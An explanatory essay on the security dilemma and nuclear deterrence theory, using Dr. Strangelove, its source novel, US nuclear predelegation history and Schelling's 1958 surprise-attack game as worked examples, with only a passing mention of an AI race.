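# Dr. Strangelove and Mutual Suspicion: Nuclear Deterrence, the Security Dilemma and the AI Race

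## Deterrence and the security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Two states can come close to war this way even if neither wants anything the other has. Scholars named the idea early in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both building nuclear arsenals and each had reason to doubt the other's intentions. Stanley Kubrick satirized those fears in his black comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the 2020s, people worried about a race between states and companies to build advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed the same vocabulary.

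### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable punishment. Defence means stopping the attack itself, and a country can have one without the other. A government that could not shoot down a single incoming missile may still deter an attack if its enemy believes that retaliation would follow and would make the attack not worth it. The American political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that deterrence can go wrong when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do, or about how likely it is to be carried out.

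A nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. If two states keep all their bombers on a handful of open airfields, whichever attacks first could disarm the other and escape nearly unhurt. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace then has a reason to attack, and it knows that the other government can see the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling worked this out as a formal game in 1958. If both states instead keep their weapons on submarines that nobody can find, an attacker gains nothing by going first, because it can still destroy the victim's cities but the victim's submarines will then destroy its own.

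Many strategists came to think that mutual vulnerability kept the peace. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, added that this arrangement is cheap and that both sides can be protected by it at once. He estimated that the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. A state could also offset its rival's expensive pursuit of a first-strike capability by spending much less to protect its own retaliatory force.

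Even a missile shield over a state's own cities is threatening to its rivals, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. This was one reason for the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. The same logic explains why some American analysts around 1960 thought both countries would be safer if the Soviets hardened their missiles against American attack.

Jervis thought this left a problem, because the United States had promised to protect Western Europe as well as itself, and a threat to fight a nuclear war over someone else's territory is harder to believe. The two sides then compete over resolve instead of weapons, and each worries about looking weak.

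Fear can produce two kinds of attack that are easily confused. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its rival is about to strike. Stephen Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example. A state attacks preventively when it expects its rival to be too strong later. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) quotes at length the Corinthian envoys in Thucydides, who were making a preventive argument when they scolded the Spartans for putting off a fight with Athens until "their strength is greater". Secure second-strike forces on both sides remove most of the reason for pre-emption. But a government whose rival does not have such forces yet and soon will may feel it has to act before then.

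### Why peaceful states arm

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, what Herz called the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" continues, even if none of them intends harm.

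The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion at the same time. In a lecture published in 1950, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins, and that historians looking back often find two half-right parties in "a terrible predicament". *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) points out that the two men explained the problem differently. Herz attributed it to the structure of a world without government, where groups must "kill or perish". Butterfield, in a 1951 book, blamed a failure of imagination. People know that their own intentions are harmless, and they cannot enter into the "counter-fear" of others who do not know it.

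Jervis found a good example of that failure in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and recommended the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth" to anyone who felt threatened. If Americans assume Moscow knows they are harmless, they will treat every Soviet objection as evidence of Soviet guilt.

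Better imagination would help, but only partly. Jervis pointed out that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves. A rival may therefore believe them and still arm against whoever comes next.

### Jervis's two conditions

If Herz's vicious circle operated at full strength everywhere, few states would be left. In 1978 Jervis asked, "Why are we not all dead?" He answered that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two factors.

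One factor is whether offence has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, an arms race tends to slow down by itself, because one side's new weapons add more to its own security than they subtract from its rival's. The rival can restore its position with a smaller purchase, which prompts a still smaller one in reply, and so on until the race levels off. When offence has the advantage, each purchase calls for a larger one in response, and waiting during a crisis can be fatal.

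Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter as much as the actual balance. In 1914 most European decision makers expected a quick war that would reward whoever moved first. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Jervis wrote that if they had known defense had the advantage, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. When they can, a peaceful state can buy forces that protect it without alarming others, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. Fortresses, for example, are clearly defensive. So was Russia's decision to build its railways on a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder to supply an army attacking across the border in either direction.

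Many people have doubted that such a line exists. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Booth and Wheeler lean towards the doubters, arguing that a shield is part of an attack if the person holding it also has a sword. They cite the missile defences that George W. Bush's administration justified as protection against Iran and North Korea. Critics abroad feared that the United States might one day strike first and use the defences to intercept any surviving missiles launched in retaliation.

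Jervis granted that many weapons are ambiguous but thought some cases were clear enough to matter. Missiles on submarines are bad at destroying other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Accurate land-based missiles with several warheads can be used either to retaliate or to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, and an observer cannot tell which use their owner intends.

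Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds. The "doubly dangerous" one, where offence has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told from defensive ones, resembles Europe before 1914. Its nuclear version would be two states with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's vulnerable missiles. In the safest world, each state relies on submarines that the other cannot hunt down, and neither takes limited nuclear war seriously. Most of history has fallen between these two, with weapons that look alike but defence somewhat ahead. In the fourth world, offence has the advantage but the weapons are distinguishable, so aggression is possible but the victim gets a warning.

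### Two games

Whether reassurance can work depends on what the two sides want, which game theorists illustrate with two games. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story of Rousseau's, hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to chase a rabbit, and if one does, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he leaves only if he suspects that someone else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected.

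The payoffs below follow a scheme in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023), with values chosen for illustration. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

**Stag hunt**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **A arms** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
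| **A restrains itself** | 2, 2 | −2, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The tables differ only in the payoff from arming while the other side does not. That payoff is 1 in the stag hunt, less than the 2 that each side gets from mutual restraint, and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *q*. A's expected payoff from restraint is then 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2. In the stag hunt, arming has an expected payoff of *q*, so restraint is better whenever *q* is above two thirds. A will arm if its confidence is lower, and anything that raises *q* past two thirds will stop it from arming. In the prisoner's dilemma, arming has an expected payoff of 3*q*, which is greater than 4*q* − 2 for every possible *q*. Even if A were certain that B would restrain itself, A would arm to take advantage. Reassurance is useless in this game unless something changes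 the payoffs, such as an authority that punishes cheating or the prospect of repeated play, which gives each side future cooperation to lose.

Restraint can be risky in the stag hunt too. If the payoff for being caught unarmed is −8 instead of −2, A must be about 89 percent sure that B will not arm before restraint is the better choice. Jervis thought the harm from trusting wrongly drove the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see whether others arm.

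Baliga and Sjöström proved that, in their version of the game, talk alone can supply the missing confidence and make peace almost certain, provided that committed aggressors are rare. This is surprising because an aggressor also wants its victim to disarm and will say whatever achieves that. If committed aggressors are common, no message can supply that confidence.

Governments do reason this way, sometimes badly. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. He concluded that Britain should build, but he never considered a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds and both save the money.

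### Frightened or ambitious?

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two opposite accounts of how a government's policy towards a rival can go wrong. In the spiral model, the government arms itself or makes threats to get a frightened rival to back down. The rival takes this as proof of hostile intent and arms in reply, and each side's defensive response confirms the other's fear. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions to satisfy an ambitious rival, which takes them as weakness and demands more. (The name can be confusing, because the model describes deterrence failing for lack of firmness.) A teaching memo on MIT OpenCourseWare notes that in both models, misperception leads leaders to expect, wrongly, that their policy will win compliance.

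The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 is a standard example of a spiral. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Germany enlarged its fleet to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests, and Britain responded by building more ships and moving closer to France. The appeasement of Hitler is the standard example of the opposite problem, in which conciliation fails to stop an aggressor. Jervis's account of it is a caution against applying the security dilemma too readily. The British had concluded that the First World War was partly a needless accident, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited. They followed a policy that would have suited a Germany motivated by fear.

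The two models imply contradictory policies, so a government has to know which kind of rival it faces. Booth and Wheeler split the problem into a dilemma of interpretation (what the other side intends) and a dilemma of response (whether to deter or reassure it). The same question arises in hindsight about any arms race or crisis: was it a spiral between frightened parties, or did one of them want something that only firmness could deny it?

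Conduct alone seldom shows whether a state is acting from hope of gain or fear of loss. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that the same hostile acts can come from either motive, and that if behaviour revealed which one, governments would presumably notice and stop. He looked instead for evidence in the archives. If a conflict was a security dilemma, the records should show that leaders were afraid in private, saw their own moves as protecting what they had, and welcomed steps to stabilise the situation. They should also show that the main obstacle to a settlement was fear of exploitation rather than the matter in dispute.

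There is some reason to expect few conflicts to pass this test cleanly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that the political scientist Andrew Kydd found, in a one-round model, that tragic spirals between states seeking only security are probably a small share of all conflicts. Other causes, such as domestic politics, can also produce what looks like mutual fear. Jervis mentions the argument that President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to win over the American public, and that an aroused public then made it harder for leaders to reduce tension.

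Reassurance does not always work on a frightened rival. Van Evera, in another MIT OpenCourseWare memo, reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception and separates them from tragic conflicts, which grow out of security competition. Jervis wrote of a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but no achievable arrangement could make them feel safe. In Jervis's account, Stalin comes close to this case, though he was also quite opportunistic. He probed in Iran and Turkey, authorised the North Korean attack on the South, and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance. Security may still have been his first aim. But Jervis could see nothing short of a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe that would have satisfied him, and Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. Jervis judged that trying to conciliate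 a state so insecure would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

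## The film and the nuclear command system it satirised

*Dr. Strangelove* begins when an insane American general orders a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union without permission, and ends when a Soviet device wipes out life on the Earth's surface. Most of the people around the general are sane and act reasonably enough given what they believe, but much of what they believe is wrong.

### From Ripper's order to the mineshaft gap

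General Jack D. Ripper commands a wing of B-52 bombers already in the air with hydrogen bombs. He thinks the fluoridation of drinking water is a communist plot against Americans' "bodily fluids", and he sends the bombers to attack under Plan R, which lets a lower-ranking commander retaliate if a Soviet attack has cut off his superiors. He then tells Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, that nobody can bring the planes back, so it should send the rest of its forces after them. His premise is mad, but he has planned carefully to leave the President no choice except an all-out attack.

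In the film, Plan R exists because a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. The Soviets might attack if they thought destroying Washington would prevent retaliation, so President Merkin Muffley approved a plan that let other commanders order it. The plan is a sound response to the senator's concern as long as every commander with that authority is sane.

Major Kong, who pilots one of the bombers, can hardly believe the order. He decides that Ripper would never have used Plan R unless the Soviets had already hit Washington, a natural inference from what he knows. His crew switch their radio to a device that blocks any message without a secret prefix, which is also sensible, since an enemy would certainly try to send false recall orders. But only Ripper knows the prefix, and he shoots himself for fear of revealing it under torture. Lindley (2009) points out in *What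 I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* that delegated authority and protection against false messages both seem like good ideas, but together they make the order almost impossible to reverse.

In the War Room, General Buck Turgidson urges Muffley to follow up with a full strike. He doubts that anyone can recall the bombers, and he argues that the Soviets will detect them on radar within fifteen minutes and retaliate with everything they have. But he says the United States has five times as many missiles, and he cites an "unofficial study" which found that an immediate all-out attack would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet nuclear force. He presents the choice as one between twenty million dead and a hundred and fifty million.

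General Turgidson would have a case for a pre-emptive attack if his premises were true, but the Soviets' only reason to strike is the bombers that Ripper has sent. Turgidson gives no weight to the possibility that Muffley could tell them the truth, and he knows less about their weapons than he thinks.

Some real strategists and generals talked much like this. Lindley compares Turgidson's speech with a table in Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. Lindley also recounts an exchange between General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC for most of the 1950s, and Robert Sprague, who co-chaired a government panel on defence. LeMay said that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When Sprague objected that this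 was not national policy, LeMay answered, "I don't care, it's my policy."

Muffley believes the Soviets will hold their fire if he can convince them that the attack is a mistake. He brings their ambassador into the War Room, telephones Premier Kissov and helps the Soviets shoot down his own planes. Words alone would have been poor evidence, because a government launching a real surprise attack might also call it an accident, but it would not give away its bombers' routes. Turgidson protests that the ambassador will "see the big board", and the ambassador does turn out to be carrying a hidden camera, but Muffley is still right to let him in.

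The ambassador then reveals that the Soviets have built a doomsday machine, which will poison the whole planet if a nuclear weapon hits their country, and which nobody can switch off. He explains that they could no longer afford the arms race and that the machine was cheap. The deciding factor was a *New York Times* report that the Americans were working on one too, which made the Soviets fear a "doomsday gap". They had mistaken a study for a programme. Muffley has never approved a doomsday machine, and Dr. Strangelove, his weapons adviser, admits that he commissioned a study of the idea but rejected it.

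A government that believed the report and was running out of money could justify building the machine, but not keeping it secret, because a threat cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Kissov planned to announce the machine at a party congress the following Monday.

A British officer at Ripper's base works out the prefix, and the surviving bombers turn back, except for Kong's. A Soviet missile has wrecked that plane's radio, so the crew never hear the recall. They fly the damaged plane to a target with skill and courage, still believing their country is under attack. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that "American heroism has become completely identified with American lunacy."

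The surface is about to become uninhabitable, so Strangelove proposes that a chosen few shelter in mineshafts for a century. Turgidson worries that the Soviets will seize more mineshafts, breed faster and win when everyone comes back up. "We must not allow a mineshaft gap!" he says. The line is a joke about the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans had feared a few years earlier. Turgidson has no evidence for his fear, and there is hardly anything left to fight over, but he still assumes that any Soviet gain is an American loss.

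### Red Alert and Schelling

The film was based on a serious thriller by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer. He published it in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant, as *Two Hours to Doom* in Britain and *Red Alert* in the United States. Lindley says George got the idea at an American airbase in England, when a passing bomber shook a coffee cup onto the floor and someone remarked that World War III would start that way. According to Boyer's *Dr. Strangelove at 40* (2004), George was also active in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

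*The Biography of the Film*, a history of the production, describes the novel's General Quinten as mentally unstable but far more lucid than Ripper. He attacks when he knows the Soviets' long-range missiles are out of action, and he argues that the United States must destroy its enemy before the enemy strikes. His assistant finds this argument so persuasive that, after Quinten dies, he considers withholding the recall code.

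When the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend a full-scale attack, the President tells them that the Soviets have buried a doomsday device under the Ural Mountains, and he cooperates with Moscow instead. One bomber gets through. To keep the peace, the President agrees to let the Soviets destroy Atlantic City in exchange for the city they expect to lose. The American bomb fails to go off, but the Soviet premier still wants to destroy an American city. The crisis ends after the President threatens an all-out attack.

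In the novel, deterrence works. The President rejects his generals' advice because he knows about the doomsday device, and he hopes that missiles which retaliate automatically will make war "profitless". Kubrick had less faith in deterrence. He told a biographer that a weak country may invite a first strike and a country growing too strong may provoke a pre-emptive one. He said it was nearly impossible to keep a balance between the two because "secrecy prevents you from knowing what the other side is doing".

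Kubrick also changed the Russians. George's premier is obstinate and apparently bent on conquest, while the film's is a drunk whose government built the doomsday machine out of fear and poverty. Much of the danger that George attributed to Soviet ambition therefore comes from mutual suspicion in the film.

Someone handed Schelling a copy of the novel on a flight in 1958, and he bought about four dozen more to give away. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, called it "one of the niftiest little analyses to come along" and considered it more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might start. He supposed that George had made up the crucial details, and he did not take the book as evidence that SAC was badly organised. He was impressed by how hard George had made the problem for his general, and by how the book went on to imagine two governments bargaining on the brink of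 war.

"Accidents do not cause war," Schelling wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident is most dangerous when leaders fear losing their weapons unless they strike at once. Schelling wanted governments to have ways of reassuring each other after an accident, for example by asking the other side "to sit still until the dust settles". Muffley's telephone call in the film is a comic version of such reassurance.

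There are two accounts of how Kubrick found the book, and both could be true. Schelling told Lindley in 2000 that Kubrick read the article when the London *Observer* reprinted it, and then contacted George. Kubrick himself credited Alastair Buchan, the director of London's Institute for Strategic Studies.

Schelling is often described as the film's technical adviser, including in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Dr. Strangelove Or* (2018), which gives no source. Schelling himself described a smaller role. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005), he recalls an afternoon and evening with Kubrick, George and two other nuclear strategists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann. He told Lindley about an afternoon with Kubrick and George. Stillman (2008) writes in *Two of the MADdest Scientists* that Kubrick was in "fairly frequent contact"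 with Schelling and Kahn, so there may have been other conversations, but that does not amount to a formal role. Schelling probably helped bring the novel to Kubrick's attention, and he certainly spent at least one long session working on the plot.

The session was about a real strategic problem. George had written his novel when bombers were the main way of delivering nuclear weapons, and by the early 1960s missiles were replacing them. A missile war would be over too quickly for a debate in a War Room. Bombers take hours to arrive, and their commanders can call them back. Stillman quotes Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, arguing in 1960 that a government can therefore safely launch aircraft on an unconfirmed warning, because it still has time to check the warning.

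To start a war with bombers, the writers needed someone who would deliberately send them and block their recall. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling remembered. They decided it required "somebody crazy in the Air Force". Schelling had hoped for a serious film, and Kubrick had set out to make one. But Kubrick found that the scenes he kept throwing out as ludicrous were the most truthful, so he turned the story into what he called a nightmare comedy.

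### Who could order a launch

*50 Years Later "Dr. Strangelove" Remains a Must-See Film* (Mason, 2014) reports that the Air Force refused to cooperate with the production because it did not find the premise credible. Kahn also dismissed the idea of a rogue general, though he thought *Red Alert* illustrated that no safety system is foolproof. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, cites a 1962 newspaper report in which SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, said only the President could start a missile countdown.

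That assurance omitted the instructions President Eisenhower had approved in late 1959, which gave top commanders, including the head of SAC, advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) announced the first documents to prove this practice, known as predelegation. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the papers suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement.

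The text of the instructions stayed secret until 2001. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), a top commander could retaliate with nuclear weapons if Soviet missiles were falling on the United States and nobody could reach the President. He could also use them to respond to a major assault on American forces abroad, even a non-nuclear one. If Soviet-bloc armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. A commander's authority lasted only until he could contact the President or a successor.

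At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that giving such power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he insisted that only six or seven top officers read the instructions. He kept tightening the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He told officials he was "very fearful of having written papers on this matter", according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

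Plan R therefore resembles a real policy, which was also meant to ensure that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the President. The film's main invention is to give a man of Ripper's rank the authority to retaliate, which Eisenhower refused to do. Washington never announced the real policy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that if it leaked, allied governments would try to restrict American weapons on their soil or even expel American forces. The secrecy weakened the policy as a deterrent, although Moscow might have guessed that someone besides the President could retaliate, and Lindley suggests that such uncertainty could itself discourage an attack.

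### Bombers in the air

Ripper can act so quickly because his planes are already airborne. The real SAC also kept armed B-52s in the air for several years, so that they would survive a Soviet attack on their airfields. General David Burchinal later said that a third of SAC's force was on airborne alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, though he was speaking from memory.

Critics said that flying bombers with live weapons invited accidents. Schelling was willing to suppose they were right, but denied that the flights made accidental war more likely. A government with some bombers safe in the air can wait out an ambiguous warning, and its rival can be calmer too. The 1966 crash of an American bomber at Palomares, Spain, fits his distinction, because it contaminated the land around the village but did not start a war.

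Schelling's argument works best for a false alarm, when leaders on both sides would like to wait. It is less reassuring if a commander wants a war, because planes already on their way to the Soviet border would give everyone else less time to stop him.

### The missing locks

The film makes starting a nuclear war look too easy. Schelling told Lindley that the novel had made the difficulty of starting one a theme, which the film partly lost. Ripper needs little more than a telephone and a code. A real officer would have had to get past the Air Force's screening for mental fitness and then deceive or recruit other people. Some weapons required two people to fire them. Even a top commander with predelegated authority was supposed to wait for a major attack, and a 1957 draft described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* required him to report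 any use to the President immediately.

The film gets other details wrong. Lindley doubts that a single wing would have had bombers waiting from the Persian Gulf to the Arctic. Real B-52s carried more bombs than Kong's, but much smaller ones. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype machine. A more serious error is Muffley's statement that the United States has a policy of never striking first with nuclear weapons. No American government had made that promise, and Eisenhower's instructions are hard to reconcile with it.

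Yet many of the safeguards that the film leaves out were rules that depended on people following them. For example, an American officer and an officer of the host country each had to use a key to launch one of the Jupiter missiles that the United States placed in Italy and Turkey. Congressman Chet Holifield said in 1961 that all the Italians had to do was hit the American with a blackjack and take his key.

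A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Early discussion of these locks was mostly about weapons in Europe. Members of Congress feared that front-line commanders would fire on their own initiative if a larger army was about to overrun them, according to documents summarised in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. A military task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, though it recommended more protection for those assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, however, told Kennedy that the task force had not looked hard enough at security. By June 1962 the White House was working on locks for NATO's weapons.

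Mason writes that most American nuclear weapons got coded locks only later in the 1960s, so most still had none when *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January 1964. Mason considers an attack like Ripper's a credible possibility until the locks were installed. That may be too strong, because a real Ripper would still have had to fool his bomber crews, but if he had succeeded, no physical barrier would have stopped them from using the weapons. The missiles on American submarines did not get coded locks until the late 1990s.

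## Schelling's surprise-attack game of 1958

Coded locks made it harder for anyone like General Ripper to start a war alone, but the two governments still had to decide how to respond to any remaining risk. If Moscow knows that an American officer might attack without orders, it has some reason to strike before he does. Washington knows this too, so it has a motive to strike before Moscow. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, tried to work out whether such reasoning could lead two rational players into a war that neither wanted.

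Schelling's example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling's version for two governments ends "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must." He wondered whether a temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself could grow through such reasoning until it did.

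Schelling first thought of giving each layer of suspicion its own probability and combining the probabilities. He dropped the idea because nothing connected one layer to the next, so each probability would have been a separate guess. He needed a game in which each side's expectations depended on the other's.

### A known chance of attack

In Schelling's game, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, which he set at 0.5, and its victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. This is a stag hunt, because attacking is the better choice only for a player who expects to be attacked. Schelling assumed that two players will choose peace if each can see that it is best for both. He admitted that this was questionable if a successful surprise was worth nearly as much as peace, since either player might then attack just to be safe.

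Ranking peace above a successful surprise attack was also a judgement about the Soviet Union, and a fairly new one in Washington. In an extract from his book *Strange Stability*, the historian of science Wilson (2025) traces the term "deterrence" to criminology. Lawyers brought it into nuclear policy, where officials argued about Soviet leaders much as criminologists had argued about felons. William Borden, then a law student, wrote in 1946 that fear of punishment did not stop ordinary murderers and would not stop a dictator. The belief that the Soviets could be deterred became more common among American commentators only around 1954, after Stalin's death.

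Schelling then added a probability *P* that a player who has chosen restraint will attack anyway. The player might be irrational, someone might launch by mistake, or the payoffs might be wrong and the player might prefer war. Ripper's attack would count towards *P*. Both players know *P* for each side. The table gives one state's payoff when *P* is the same for both.

| | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0.2 | *P* = 0.8 |
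|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose restraint** | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **It attacks, its rival chooses restraint** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **It chooses restraint, its rival attacks** | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Both attack** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *P* is 0.2 and both choose restraint, the chance that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The payoffs from cases in which only one side attacks cancel out, since each state is as likely to be the attacker as the victim. A state that attacks deliberately achieves surprise 80 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.4. Restraint is still the better choice if the rival chooses it too.

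When *P* is 0.8 and the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack is worth 0.1. Attack is also better if the rival attacks, because 0 is more than −0.1. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, though neither side's preferences between peace and war have changed.

The point at which this happens is easy to find. A state can leave its own *P* out of the comparison, because if it is going to attack by accident, its choice makes no difference. With probability 1 − *P* the rival holds back, and the state gets 1 from restraint or *h* from attacking. With probability *P* the rival attacks, and the state gets −*h* from restraint or 0 from attacking. Restraint is therefore better when

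(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*.

The *Ph* terms cancel, which leaves *P* < 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, restraint survives as long as each side's chance of an unintended attack is below one half. If a surprise attack achieved little, so that *h* was 0.1, the two sides could tolerate a *P* of almost 0.9.

These payoffs make restraint relatively easy to sustain, because Schelling set the victim's loss equal to the attacker's gain. If the victim lost 8 instead of 0.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, restraint would hold only while *P* was below about 6 percent.

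If the two states are not equally reliable, the more reliable one can be the first to want war. Suppose the reliable state has a *P* of 0.2, its rival has a *P* of 0.8, and *h* is 0.5 again. For the reliable state, restraint is worth −0.14 and attack is worth 0.1, so it attacks. The unreliable state would prefer mutual restraint (0.46 against 0.4), but it can predict the attack, so it attacks too.

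### All or nothing

In this game, each round of fear does not add to the danger, although the story of the burglar suggests that it would. When *P* is 0.2 on both sides, the chance that at least one player attacks is 36 percent, however long the two think about each other's fears. Each can see that the other has too little reason to attack, so neither has to fear a pre-emptive attack, or fear that the other fears one.

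Above the limit, both attack at once. If *P* is 0.49 on each side, both choose restraint and have a 26 percent chance of getting through without an attack. If it is 0.51, they have no chance. So fear of attack either changes nothing or makes war certain. If the two *P*s differ, only the larger one affects the choice. Once it is over the limit, both states attack even if the other is zero.

Schelling checked this by having the players take turns, each representing another round of "he thinks I think". Each player works backwards from the last move. If the danger from all the remaining turns exceeds either player's limit, whoever moves first attacks immediately. Otherwise neither player ever chooses to attack. Splitting the same total risk over more turns doesn't change the result.

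The answer to Schelling's question was partly yes. Two rational players can end up in a war that neither wanted, but only if the original risk is high enough to justify an attack by itself. This result depends on both sides knowing *P*. In later theorists' models, where neither side knows the other's motives, fear does spread step by step.

### Nervous people and imperfect radar

Schelling could get the gradual build-up he was looking for if he stopped assuming that the two men calculate whether to shoot. Suppose instead that the householder is more likely to shoot the more frightened he is. The burglar notices this and becomes more frightened himself, which frightens the householder further. The chance that one of them shoots keeps rising, even though neither ever decides to.

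A rational government that calculates its best move should either attack or not, rather than attack with some probability. Schelling suggested that a group might behave more like the nervous householder. If council members have different thresholds for supporting an attack, and some are absent on the day of the vote, a greater threat from abroad will make a majority for war more likely but not certain.

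His main solution was to assume a warning system that makes mistakes. An operator may take an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or take a seagull for a plane and set off a "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. More money can reduce both errors, but with a given system, responding on less evidence means fewer missed attacks and more false alarms. A frightened government that accepts weaker evidence can therefore become more likely to start a war by mistake.

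The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described this danger at a press conference in 1958. He said that meteors showed up on Soviet radar too, and that if Soviet bombers took off in response, the two air fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that a real attack was under way.

In Schelling's model, each state chooses how sensitive its warning system should be. In the formula below, small letters refer to the state itself and capitals to its rival, except that *h* is the same for both. The state's warning system detects a real attack with probability *r*, and *p* is the chance that the state attacks when it should not. If *f* is the chance of an attack caused by a false alarm and *m* is the chance of one from any other cause, then *p* = *m* + *f* − *mf*. Raising *r* also raises *f*. If both sides mean to keep the peace, the state's expected payoff is

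(1 − *p*)(1 − *P*) + *p*(1 − *P*)*h*(1 − *R*) − *P*(1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *r*).

The first term is the value of peace. The second is what the state gains if it attacks by mistake and its rival's warning fails. The third is what it loses if the rival attacks and its own warning fails. A more sensitive warning system reduces that loss but makes peace less likely. When *P* rises, the loss matters more, so the state will usually accept more false alarms. This raises *p*, and the rival then has the same reason to make its own system more sensitive.

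Whether the process stops depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each state raises its false-alarm rate by half of any increase in the other's. If one state's rate rises by one percentage point for some outside reason, the responses shrink, and the rates settle about 1.3 points higher for that state and 0.7 for its rival. If each state instead raises its rate by 1.2 times the other's increase, each response is larger than the last and the rates do not settle. In general, the rates settle only if the product of the two reaction strengths is less than 1.

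In this model, one state's fear does not always increase the other's. A more watchful rival is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake brings less benefit. If the rival's detection improves a great deal with only a few more false alarms, a state's best response may be to make its own detection system less sensitive.

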